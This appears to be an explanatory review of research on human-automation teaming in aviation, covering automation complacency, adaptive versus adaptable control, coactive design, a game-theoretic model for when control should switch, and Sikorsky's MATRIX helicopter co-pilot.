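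Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the claim that their navigation skills faded rests on their own reports that they were once well trained. A helpful copilot would also have caught some of the errors. Still, these limits don't easily explain why the same pilots handled the aircraft well but navigated poorly. The contrast suggests that hand-flying practice alone is not enough. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice more without the flight director and rehearse navigation and diagnosis, possibly on ordinary computers. They also want pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubt that people can learn to do this with a system that seldom fails.

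### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

More automation is expected to improve performance and reduce workload in normal operation. But if watching dulls awareness and skill, the more the automation does, the worse people should recover when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" means degree of automation. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation, in which +1 means that more automation always went with better results and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance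 and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task manually.

The effect looked far stronger when the added automation began to choose actions for the person instead of only analyzing information. In six experiments that made this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six had measured manual performance after a failure, and the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so the result is better treated as a promising idea than as a finding. If it holds, designers could automate as much of the analysis as they liked, provided that people kept some part in choosing what to do.

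The meta-analysis also gives little support to the common advice that a medium level of automation is best. Endsley and David Kaber had pursued that idea in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reasoning that sharing a task at intermediate levels would keep people involved. Across the 18 experiments, each step up in automation tended to add some risk, and no level was low enough to bring the benefits without it. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people reported a higher workload with more automation, the opposite of what designers usually expect.

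Most of this evidence comes from students. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, only one used professionals. They were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on their performance.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect, a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but reduces situation awareness and makes failures harder to handle. Licensed nuclear power plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of the whole plant, with varying amounts of help from a computer. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how crews dealt with failures, and situation awareness rose with more automation. They concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

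Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment did not test how crews cope when automation fails. A valve in the plant failed, while the computer that helped with the procedures kept working. They think a good aid might well help a crew manage a broken valve, but that this doesn't show how a crew would manage if the aid itself broke. They also point out that the awareness test had operators say which readings were important, when it should have had them say what the readings were, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. In their own ratings, operators did report more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation, as expected.

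The first of these objections is the most serious. However, Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect holds for real operators. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning make a broader argument, which a better experiment would not necessarily answer. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot use results on simple tasks to deduce how people will perform in a control room.

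Experiments on students could overestimate or underestimate complacency in airline crews. Professional pilots know their systems, work in pairs and follow procedures that make them check each other. But they also see failures much less often. An experimenter has to produce several failures within an hour or two to measure how participants respond, and each one reminds them that the machine can be wrong. A pilot may go years without such a reminder, so the experiments might underestimate complacency in the cockpit. The airline pilots' poor navigation shows that a professional license does not guarantee every skill, but it does not establish that a higher degree of automation would have made them worse.

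### Ten minutes of manual control

One proposed remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time, before anything has gone wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with much the same simulation as in 1993, in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). People did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for three 30-minute sessions while watching an automated system that monitored the engines.

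In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, and then the automation resumed. In a second group, people were given the task back only if they had missed too many of the automation's failures. The control groups had the automation on throughout. All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had been given the task back detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was again doing the monitoring.

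This is encouraging, since ten minutes is a short time to spend for better monitoring afterward. Parasuraman's 1996 experiment did not establish why monitoring improved. Doing the job may have refreshed people's understanding of the engine display, or any interruption may have been enough to make them look at it again. No control group had a different kind of break, which would have separated these explanations. The sessions also ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so the experiment cannot show how often a crew on a ten-hour flight would need to repeat it.

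The method would be harder to use in an aircraft. A crew could easily take back a task on a fixed schedule in calm conditions, but each transfer of control could cause confusion. Returning the task only to pilots who need it requires measuring how well they monitor the automation. This was possible in the laboratory because the automation failed often, but automation in a modern airliner almost never fails, so there would be few missed failures on which to base the measurement.

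### Who decides when to switch

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, blames many of automation's unexpected harms on designers who fix in advance what the machine does and how much control it has. The alternative is to let the division of work change during use. In an *adaptable* system the person makes the change, and in an *adaptive* system the machine does. An ordinary autopilot is adaptable when a pilot presses the button to engage it. When it disconnects by itself, the machine makes the change, whether or not the crew is ready.

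Adaptive automation is meant to take the person into account. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes US Navy research on fighter cockpits, where pilots could not process all the information they received in the time they had. Researchers hoped a computer could keep the workload at a suitable level by taking tasks over and giving them back. The computer might respond to events in the mission or to measurements of the pilot, which later systems for monitoring a pilot's condition also use. It could take over all or part of a task, or change how the pilot does it, for instance by replacing a manual control with a spoken command. Morrison charts the possible combinations and marks several as having little or no data behind them.

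The Navy researchers also noticed that people tend to hold on to tasks that are easy or rewarding. They therefore recommended automating the harder and less rewarding tasks, which pilots would give up most readily. That should make the switch smoother, but pilots would also lose practice at the tasks where they may need it most later.

A pilot who decides when tasks change hands always knows who is doing what, at least at the moment of transfer. But an overloaded pilot may have no time to delegate, and a complacent pilot, unaware of the complacency, sees no reason to take a task back. Automation that decides the transfers could act in both situations. However, it might change the pilot's job without the pilot noticing, or hand over a task while the pilot is busy with something the automation cannot detect.

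Scallen and Hancock tested adaptive automation with pilots in a flight simulation in *Implementing adaptive function allocation* (2001) and wrote that systematic research was still sparse. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 on work relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust in it was healthier when the automation changed in response to events or to the person's state and made those changes visible. These are averages across industrial tasks, however, and may not hold in flight, where pilots cannot stop work to sort out who is doing what, as factory workers usually can.

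One compromise is to let both the operator and the machine change the level of automation. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm in which the machine normally set the level but the operator could override it. The researchers compared this hybrid with fixed, purely adaptive and purely adaptable automation, and found that it improved performance. Operators overrode the machine when they felt the need and had the time. In a sudden emergency, they might have neither the time nor the awareness to do so, and the machine's setting would stand.

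## Two methods for designing shared control

Adaptive and adaptable automation differ in who moves a task between the person and the machine, but both assign it to only one of them at a time. Coactive design instead treats the whole job as joint work and has designers list what each party needs from the other at every step. Two papers from August 2026 still assign control to one party at a time and calculate when it should switch.

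### The case against levels of automation

Matthew Johnson flew airplanes and helicopters for the US Navy before he became an AI researcher at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). He and his colleagues developed coactive design there because they thought the existing methods shared a flaw. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that supervisory control, adaptive automation and several rival approaches all use levels of autonomy, such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten, to judge the machine and decide who gets which task.

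A level of automation records who does a task, but not what the other party has to do meanwhile. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) accept that systems should be able to change level during use, but knowing what to change and when is difficult because moving one task can disturb others that depend on it. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's contrast between playing a solo and playing a duet. Duet partners have to listen to each other and keep time together, which a list of who plays which notes doesn't show.

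Johnson and colleagues' central term is interdependence, the relationships that let people and machines manage what they need from each other. Some of these needs are "hard", meaning the job cannot go ahead unless somebody meets them. Others are "soft", meaning the job could go ahead anyway but would go better with a warning, a progress report or an offer of help. They suspect that the handling of soft needs separates great teams from good ones, though this is an impression, not a measured result.

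Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a pilot who engages an autopilot no longer has to hold the altitude but must know which mode is active.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Coactive design turns these needs into three kinds of requirement, each of which applies to both parties.

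- **Observability** means that each party shows the other the relevant parts of its own status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It also has to be able to read the other's signals.
- **Predictability** means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on its actions when planning.
- **Directability** means that each party can influence what the other does, by a command or by something milder, such as a suggestion or a warning.

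The crew of Flight 447 got no message that the airspeeds were unreliable, which was a failure of observability. The flight director's bars were hard to predict because they came back by themselves. The crew could have switched the bars off, so they did have directability.

Designers should aim for only as much of each property as the chosen way of working needs. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. On Qantas Flight 32, for example, the display kept listing actions the crew had already completed.

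### An interdependence table for a helicopter landing

The method's main tool is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each step requires. The designer then rates how well each person or machine that might perform the step could do it alone: green for able, yellow for able but not fully reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. The designer also rates each person or machine that might help. In this second rating, green means the help would make the work more efficient, yellow means it would make the work more reliable, orange means the performer cannot do the step without it, and red means no help is possible.

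The ratings in the table below are invented for illustration. The example is a landing in a dusty clearing by a helicopter with one pilot and a computer that can fly the aircraft and scan the ground with a laser.

| Step | Performer | Supporter | What each must see | What each must expect | What each must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a spot | Pilot (green) | Computer marks level ground (green) | Pilot: the marked areas. Computer: the pilot's choice | Pilot: how much room the computer leaves around the rotor | Pilot: the spot. Computer: can flag a spot as too small |
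| Check the surface | Computer (yellow, because tall grass can look like solid ground) | Pilot looks at it (yellow) | Pilot: the camera picture and the scan. Computer: the pilot's answer | Pilot: a question whenever the scan is doubtful, and no descent until it is answered | Pilot: can rule the spot out. Computer: can propose another |
| Fly the approach | Pilot or computer (green) | The other one watches height and speed (yellow) | Both: who is flying, and the planned path | Both: the height at which dust will hide the ground | Pilot: the path, or who flies. Computer: can warn of a fast descent |
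| Touch down in dust, computer flying | Computer (yellow) | Pilot (red, with no view of the ground) | Pilot: whether the computer still has a reliable position | Pilot: an automatic climb if the position is lost | Pilot: can order a climb |
| Touch down in dust, pilot flying | Pilot (orange) | Computer shows sideways drift (orange) | Pilot: drift and height. Computer: the pilot's control inputs | Computer: whether the pilot means to land or climb | Pilot: can ask the computer to hold position |

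The two touchdown rows show why the ratings matter. A scale of levels would label the first row "computer lands, pilot supervises", which sounds safe even though a pilot who cannot see the ground cannot judge the landing and is not much of a backup if the computer fails. So the designer has to settle who will land before the dust rises, and the computer has to be able to climb away without help.

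The surface check follows an example from Johnson and colleagues, a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. When the robot could not tell whether it could drive through an obstacle, it sent a person a picture and a yes-or-no question. If the person took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself. That default may suit a slow ground vehicle, but a helicopter over doubtful terrain should stay in the air until it has an answer.

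Drake et al. used interdependence analysis, along with modeling and simulation, in a capstone design project on a crewed vertical-takeoff aircraft that launches its own drone.

### The method in a robot contest

Johnson's team at IHMC used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose. Signals took at least half a second to cross the network. Twenty-six teams qualified, and IHMC won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

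The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. The team then made the replay advance one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement, but an operator who saw an error coming could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

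The team used 50 of these scripts in its five hose runs. Half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures. The team had also kept a laborious method of moving the robot's arm one joint at a time. The operator used it for only 1% of arm commands, but without it the team would have failed three of the five runs. Airlines face a similar choice about hand-flying, because crews seldom need it but still have to be able to do it.

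IHMC's win does not prove that its design method was responsible. All the teams operated the same simulated robot, but IHMC also put a great deal of work into its walking software, and it did not enter a second system designed without the method for comparison. Its operator could also pause to think, unlike a helicopter pilot descending into dust.

### More autonomy and less understanding

The group had earlier tested its central warning, that a more autonomous machine can make a team worse if designers neglect interdependence. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), 24 students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software partner. The student and the software searched nine rooms for colored blocks and delivered them in a set order. Neither could see the other or any blocks outside their own room.

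The researchers programmed the partner to carry out its tasks perfectly and remember everything it had seen, so that misplaced trust in faulty automation could not explain a bad result. It reported when it had finished a task and nothing else. Every student played under four conditions:

| Condition | What the student ordered | What the partner chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every basic action, such as going to a room and then entering it | Nothing |
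| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to and entering a room | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a particular color | Where to search |
| 4 | Achieving the goal, in a single command | Everything, including which color to fetch next |

As the partner's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to work with but felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were statistically significant. In condition 4, the two players more often carried blocks of the same color, which wasted effort, and the partner blocked the student from entering a room far more often than in any other condition. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students picked condition 3 and 17% picked condition 4. They also preferred to play under condition 3 again.

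The evidence that teams performed worse is weaker. Teams took longer on average at the highest level of autonomy than at an intermediate level, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. They add that 83% of students did not get their fastest time in condition 4, but with four conditions, chance alone would produce about 75%. Players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in condition 4, which is too few to show much.

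The experiment gives good evidence that autonomy without communication confuses people, and weak evidence that it slows them down. It did not test whether the remedy, better observability, removes the confusion. A fifth condition could have tested this by having a fully autonomous partner announce which color it was going to fetch. The researchers also ranked their conditions partly by Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which is a little awkward because their group objects to designing with such scales.

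### Calculating when control should pass

Coactive design specifies what a pilot needs in order to take over but has no formula for when to do it. In *Flip-Team* (2026), Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign try to provide one by adapting a mathematical game in which two opponents compete for control of a system. They turn the opponents into partners who try to minimize a single shared total cost.

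The model needs the following quantities:

- The state, *x*, describes how far the system is from where it should be, for instance an aircraft's height error and vertical speed. A separate variable records whether the human or the machine has control.
- Each time step has a running cost, which depends on *x* and on who has control. It covers both poor performance and the effort of controlling.
- Switching has a cost *h* for the human, such as the effort of shifting attention, and a cost *a* for the machine.
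- The override probability, *p*, is the chance that the human takes control after choosing to intervene when the machine has not asked to hand over.

Let *D* be the future cost with the machine in control at the next step, minus the future cost with the human in control. When *D* is positive, human control has the lower future cost, before counting the cost of switching.

While the machine is flying, there are three sensible options. Keeping machine control costs nothing extra. A unilateral override costs *h* and saves *D* with probability *p*, so it beats keeping machine control when *D* is more than *h/p*. An agreed handover costs *h + a* but always succeeds. Compared with an override, it removes a failure risk of 1 − *p*, so it is worth the extra *a* when *D* is more than *a*/(1 − *p*). This gives three ranges:

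- **Keep machine control** if *D* is below *h/p*.
- **Override** if *D* is between *h/p* and *a*/(1 − *p*).
- **Hand over by agreement** if *D* is above *a*/(1 − *p*).

The middle range exists only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h + a*). For smaller *p*, the printed theorem is wrong. It prescribes an agreed handover when *D* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), but by the paper's own costs a handover is worthwhile only when *D* exceeds *h + a*. For example, with *h* = 0.35, *a* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.4, the theorem prescribes a handover that saves 0.34 but costs 0.55.

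When the human has control, control passes to the machine only if both agree and the switch saves at least *h + a*.

#### An example with one variable

Banik and Hovakimyan's simplest system has a single variable, *x*, whose target value is zero. In each step of a tenth of a second, human control shrinks *x* by 9% and machine control shrinks it by 6%. Human control also has a higher running cost, 1.2*x*² per step against 1.0*x*² for the machine. The switching costs are 0.35*x*² for the human and 0.2*x*² for the machine. Since all the costs scale with *x*², it is enough to work out the case where *x* = 1.

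Suppose an override succeeds 80% of the time. This is above the minimum of 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, so there is a range in which overriding is best. It runs from 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44, to 0.2/0.2, or 1.0. Working backward from the last of 40 steps gives the first three values of *D* in this table. The fourth is made up, because *D* never gets that high in this system.

| Situation | *D* | Extra cost of keeping machine control | Extra cost of override | Extra cost of agreed handover | Best choice |
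|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.55 | Keep |
| Eighth step from the end | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Keep |
| First step | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 | Override |
| Invented case | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.55 | Hand over |

The extra costs are relative to a future in which the human already has control. In the first-step row, for example, the override fails 20% of the time and leaves the machine in control, which contributes 0.2 × 0.63, or about 0.13. Adding the human's switching cost of 0.35 gives 0.48.

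The best choice depends on how many steps remain in the run. The human corrects errors faster, and with 40 steps left, this avoids enough error to outweigh the drawbacks of human control. Near the end, too little error can still be avoided to justify choosing the human.

#### What the simulations tested

All the published tests are simulations of linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed multiple of the present one plus the effect of the controls. No people took part. The researchers used a formula to simulate the human and chose the simulated human's skill and override probability.

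In one test, a simulated car had to stay in the middle of its lane. The upper bound on cost was 270 when the machine always drove, 223 when the human always drove and about 220 with the switching rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the human drive, and the switching rule lowered the bound by about another 1%.

A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), tested the rule on a simulated quadrotor that had to descend to a set height. It reports an average cost of 40.5 with the rule, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. The rule therefore reduced the cost by 6% and 11%, respectively. The paper claims reductions of 35% and 47% in its conclusion, but its results do not support those figures.

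A cruder rule, which gave the human control whenever the error passed a fixed limit, did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but this rule averaged 0.92 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for their own method. Bad timing is a more likely explanation, because the model's penalty for switching grows with the square of the error, and this rule waits until the error is large.

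#### A pilot who needs time

The model leaves out the time a person needs to become ready to take control. A successful override takes effect at the next step, and the simulated human immediately controls the system as well as ever. The cost *h* can stand for the effort of switching attention, but the model applies it once, and the human then performs normally. A real pilot who has just looked up from a chart may fly badly for some time. Under the model's assumptions, a competent pilot on Flight 447 would have been holding the aircraft level a tenth of a second after the autopilot disconnected.

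The model allows a person to decline a handover from the machine by doing nothing, in which case the machine keeps control. This works only if the machine can still fly the aircraft.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier transfer-of-control strategies that weigh the quality of a person's decision against the delay in getting it and the burden of coordinating. Some of this work also covers urgent actions and actions that can be interrupted. Banik and Hovakimyan call earlier methods of this kind heuristic, meaning that they lack a principled test for when to switch. Their own test is more exact, but it leaves out the delay that matters most in a cockpit.

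Choosing the numbers for the rule is also difficult. The first paper treats *p* as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which depends partly on the interface. The companion paper treats it as the chance that the person uses their authority to override at all, which depends on attention and trust. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating this chance by counting how often people have intervened before. In an airliner, this count would build up as slowly as any measure of how well pilots monitor, and it would come mostly from routine flights.

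This is an old problem. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a complaint from 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed that human performance data would be available for the specific conditions of each new design.

The two methods could complement each other. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest using alerts and workload management to change how readily people intervene, and a designer could use an interdependence table to work out what those alerts have to convey. The table could also show where the model's assumptions fail, as in the dust, where the pilot cannot take over at all.

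### Whether "teaming" adds anything

William Kaliardos of the FAA thinks much of the talk about teams obscures the engineering. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), he agrees with Johnson's group about levels of automation, for reasons that come from approving aircraft. The FAA may examine hundreds of separate functions on an aircraft, including how the designer implemented each one and what the crew is supposed to do. Assigning a single level of automation to the whole aircraft hides those details.

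Kaliardos uses cars to show how much detail a scale of automation levels can leave out. Even a coarse breakdown of driving by function, normal or backup operation, and decision or action produces 24 combinations, without specifying which ones a human performs, while the car industry's standard has six levels. Such a scale may be harmless as a description, but an FAA advisory committee on drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight appeared to recommend using levels to set pilot qualifications and equipment requirements. Kaliardos objects that those requirements should depend on exactly how the person and the automation interact.

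He objects to "teaming" because it describes machines in human terms that nobody can test. An engineer cannot check whether a computer has "mutual trust" or "shared understanding" until somebody specifies what the computer must do. The FAA already discourages manufacturers from giving "situation awareness" as the purpose of a cockpit display. The stated purposes of the traffic display in a collision-avoidance system include helping pilots spot other aircraft through the window and prepare for a maneuver.

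Kaliardos also argues that the new vocabulary repackages old advice. He takes four recommendations from the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming*: people should be able to understand and predict an AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. He replaces "AI" with "automation", and all four remain equally true. The one real difference he allows is that machine learning can make it harder to explain why a system produced a particular result.

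This criticism applies to coactive design too, since the four recommendations closely resemble observability, predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues trace these properties to earlier research, including a 2004 list of ten challenges in making automation a "team player". They added a procedure for turning the properties into requirements for a particular job.

The best defense of the word "teaming" is Johnson and Vera's *No AI Is an Island* (2019), published three years before Kaliardos's paper. It defines teaming intelligence as the knowledge, skills and strategies needed to manage interdependence. Johnson and Vera argue that people tend to trust machines blindly or distrust them outright because machines give few clues to their competence. People can adjust their trust to a machine's actual ability when they can see what it is doing, predict it and limit it. Johnson and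 Vera still use levels of automation, but only to describe some of the ways to organize a team.

Their strongest evidence is a planning program that NASA Ames supplied for the Mars rovers in 2002. Engineers entered each day's activities, typically 500 to 700 with about as many constraints, and pressed a button marked "Plan All". The program produced a schedule that got the most science out of the available resources. But it also moved everything around, so the engineers could hardly check or change the schedule, and they nicknamed the program "the blender".

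The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. NASA added one, but specialists who watched the engineers work concluded that pinning didn't fix the underlying problem. The specialists had the programmers write a new algorithm that still improved the schedule but changed the engineers' own choices as little as possible. Planning became much faster, and NASA used the system for later Mars missions and the International Space Station.

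Johnson and Vera conclude that designers cannot add teamwork at the end through a better screen, because teamwork may require a different underlying algorithm. The Mars case supports that conclusion, but it also supports Kaliardos. Thinking about teamwork helped the specialists find the requirement to "move the user's activities as little as possible", but engineers can state and test that requirement as a precise function without referring to trust or teams.

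More recent proposals still need the same translation. Aerospace America reports that Pritchett said at a 2026 aviation conference that a machine teammate should recognize when it is reaching its limits and ask for help. To get such a system approved, a manufacturer would have to specify the limits, how the system detects them, and how many seconds of warning the pilot will get.

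## Sikorsky's MATRIX: a helicopter co-pilot that stays on

The helicopter maker Sikorsky has been developing a computer co-pilot called MATRIX since 2013. It is meant to return a task to the pilot only when the pilot is ready for it. MATRIX can fly a helicopter from takeoff to landing with two, one or no pilots aboard, and it keeps running in the background when a pilot flies by hand.

In 2014, DARPA started a program with similar aims, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS). DARPA's document of the same name describes a removable kit that would add automation to existing aircraft and let them fly with smaller crews. Daniel Patt, who managed the program, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Eyes Greater Cockpit Automation* that it could help change the pilot "from a systems operator to a mission supervisor". DARPA awarded the main contracts to Sikorsky, Lockheed Martin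 and Aurora Flight Sciences (DARPA, 2015). Lockheed Martin bought Sikorsky in 2015, and MATRIX became the core of ALIAS. The Army received a Black Hawk with MATRIX in 2026, a delivery that DARPA calls the program's capstone.

Supervising a mission is the kind of job that leaves people inattentive and out of practice. Sikorsky addresses this with "pilot-directed autonomy", in which the pilot chooses how much the computer does and can change this during the flight.

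### From sensors to rotor blades

A helicopter pilot uses both hands and both feet. The left hand moves the collective, a lever that changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together and makes the aircraft climb or descend. The right hand moves the cyclic, a stick that tilts the rotor's thrust to send the aircraft forward, backward or sideways. The feet push pedals that turn the nose. A change to one control usually requires a change to the others, so hovering in a wind takes constant attention.

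MATRIX uses cameras, laser scanners and radar to measure the terrain and obstacles, and other sensors to measure the aircraft's position and speed. Planning software turns a destination and a set of limits into a route. The system then uses flight-control laws, the formulas that relate a desired motion to control movements, to calculate how to follow the route, and actuators move the controls.

The best independent description of the hardware comes from a NASA team that ran its own software on two of Sikorsky's research helicopters (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024, *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS*). One, a modified S-76B known as SARA, keeps its traditional flight controls, which electric servos move when the computer flies. The other is a Black Hawk in which Sikorsky replaced all the mechanical controls with fly-by-wire ones (Daigle, 2019). Both helicopters can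 follow a path that specifies a position, an altitude and the time to be there.

Unlike an ordinary autopilot, MATRIX can make its own plan and revise it. In AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* (2022), Igor Cherepinsky, by then director of Sikorsky Innovations, says the computer continuously runs through the aircraft's checklist and can land or return to base if something essential to the mission fails. For a search over water, it calculates how far a person may have drifted and designs a search pattern to suit the aircraft's sensors. Cherepinsky says this finds the target about 30% faster than a typical pattern.

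### Three ways to command it

| What the pilot uses | What the pilot decides | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | The destination, the task and limits such as altitude, speed and no-fly zones | Plans and flies the route, avoids obstacles and finds a landing spot |
| Inceptors, a pair of hand controllers | Direction, speed and height from moment to moment | Works out the control movements and steadies the aircraft when the pilot lets go |
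| Conventional controls | Every control movement | Compares the movements with the plan and the limits of safe flight |

A pilot using the tablet doesn't have to enter every waypoint. A Sikorsky test pilot writes in Rotor & Wing's *Matrix* that the pilot can give an instruction as broad as "take me to position X" and specify what to do on arrival. The pilot can edit the resulting plan before or during the flight. An Army pilot who flew SARA told DARPA (2018) that he could "re-suggest, re-route or re-plan on the fly". In these cases the computer keeps flying while the pilot changes its instructions, so much of the teamwork requires no transfer of control.

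The inceptors let a pilot steer without balancing the controls. Eric Adams, a journalist with no previous helicopter hours, maneuvered SARA around an airfield after about 45 minutes of instruction, with a test pilot beside him. *What is it like to fly a helicopter with a tablet?* (Adams, 2019) describes the helicopter steadying itself each time he let go. The research Black Hawk has no separate inceptors. Its standard controls do the same job in the autonomous modes, which saves space but means the same stick can have different effects in different modes.

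Cherepinsky told Adams that "nailing the interface is really hard", because the pilot has to convey an intention as well as a command. Sikorsky also had to consider accidental touches, so it left pinch-to-zoom off its tablet map. NASA's test pilots had similar trouble with a bulky tablet NASA supplied for its own software. One pilot reported that a flight-suit sleeve had pressed buttons, and pilots found the screen hard to read in sunlight.

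### What stays on and what switches

Cherepinsky told Breaking Defense in 2017 that his team had decided early on against a computer that is either on or off. Even if a pilot flies the whole mission by hand, MATRIX checks the flight's progress against the plan and the pilot's inputs against the limits of safe flight. It can also suggest that the pilot is overloaded and offer to take over some tasks.

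Keeping the system on makes it easier to pass control to the machine. The computer already has the plan and the aircraft's state, so a busy pilot doesn't have to set up an autopilot before getting help. It helps less when control passes back to the pilot, because someone who has flown hands-off for two hours may be just as out of practice whether or not the computer stayed on.

Control of the aircraft still switches between the pilot and the automation. In Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022), the test pilot Benjamin Williamson says pilots will move between autonomous and piloted modes "with the literal flip of a switch". This is compatible with Cherepinsky's principle if "always on" refers to the system's monitoring and the switch determines whether the pilot or the automation flies.

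Adams describes an even simpler transfer. The pilot's input on the conventional controls immediately overrides the computer's. When the pilot lets go, MATRIX re-engages and either continues its mission or holds the latest heading and attitude. This is convenient for a quick correction, but letting go is a weak sign of what the pilot intends. The pilot may be handing over the aircraft, reaching for a radio or suddenly ill. If the pilot is ill, automatic re-engagement could save everyone aboard. Otherwise, the pilot needs to know whether the helicopter will resume its mission or hold its heading and attitude.

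NASA chose a different rule for an automatic collision-avoidance function it tested on SARA. The pilot could cancel the function with a button or by moving the inceptors, and had to press the button to turn it back on (Rorie and Smith, 2024, *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*). This takes an extra action, but it makes the return of control to the computer deliberate.

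### How it would know that the pilot is ready

Cherepinsky said in 2017 that in a crisis MATRIX would return tasks to manual control only when it "knows you're ready to take them". Sikorsky's public descriptions don't explain how MATRIX would determine this, and the research helicopters could return control without checking that the pilot was ready. On SARA, according to Baccheschi and colleagues, a pilot can disconnect the automation by moving the collective, by pulling a trigger on an inceptor or from a cockpit panel. Protection software can also disconnect it when the aircraft exceeds a limit or a piece of equipment fails. The Black Hawk's automation also disconnects automatically after some failures.

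This arrangement was reasonable in NASA's flights because each helicopter had a Sikorsky safety pilot in the left seat whose job was to be ready to take over. A production helicopter with one busy pilot would need another way to ensure that readiness. Sikorsky may have designed one that it has not described.

One option is to ask the pilot. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes an experimental assistant for air taxis that, like airline crews, waits for an acknowledgement after telling the pilot something. The acknowledgement confirms that the pilot has received the message, but it is poor evidence that the pilot understands the situation. The right-seat copilot on Air France 447 immediately said "I have the controls" and would have passed such a test.

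Sensors on the pilot's body are another option. NASA's pilots on the Sikorsky helicopters wore eye-tracking glasses, a forehead sensor for brain activity and a chest device for heart rate and breathing. The researchers collected these data for later study and did not use them to decide whether the pilot or the automation should fly. The forehead sensor sometimes slipped and partly blocked one pilot's view, and another pilot had to keep adjusting the glasses. A more comfortable version could detect that a pilot was asleep or had not looked at the instruments for ten minutes, but it might not detect that a pilot was looking straight at an airspeed display without realizing it was wrong.

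A more direct test would be to return part of the job and see how the pilot handles it. For example, the computer could return control of the heading while still holding the height, then return the rest once the pilot was steering sensibly. MATRIX seems well suited to this because it already compares a pilot's inputs with the plan. But the method takes time, and the computer must be able to fly the aircraft during the test.

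### "Never be intrusive"

The test pilot writing in Rotor & Wing promises that MATRIX "will always be present and will never be intrusive", and that the pilot will always choose the level of automation. But he also writes that it could notify the pilot of a dangerous input or, in extreme cases, "disallow" it. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)* reports that the system can take over at any time if the crew is about to crash. Yet Adams found that a pilot who moves the controls overrides the computer.

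According to the Rotor & Wing article, the computer's power to block an input depends on the level of autonomy the pilot has selected, which could reconcile these accounts. A pilot could agree before takeoff that the computer may refuse a descent into a hillside. The refusal would still be intrusive, but the pilot would have consented to it.

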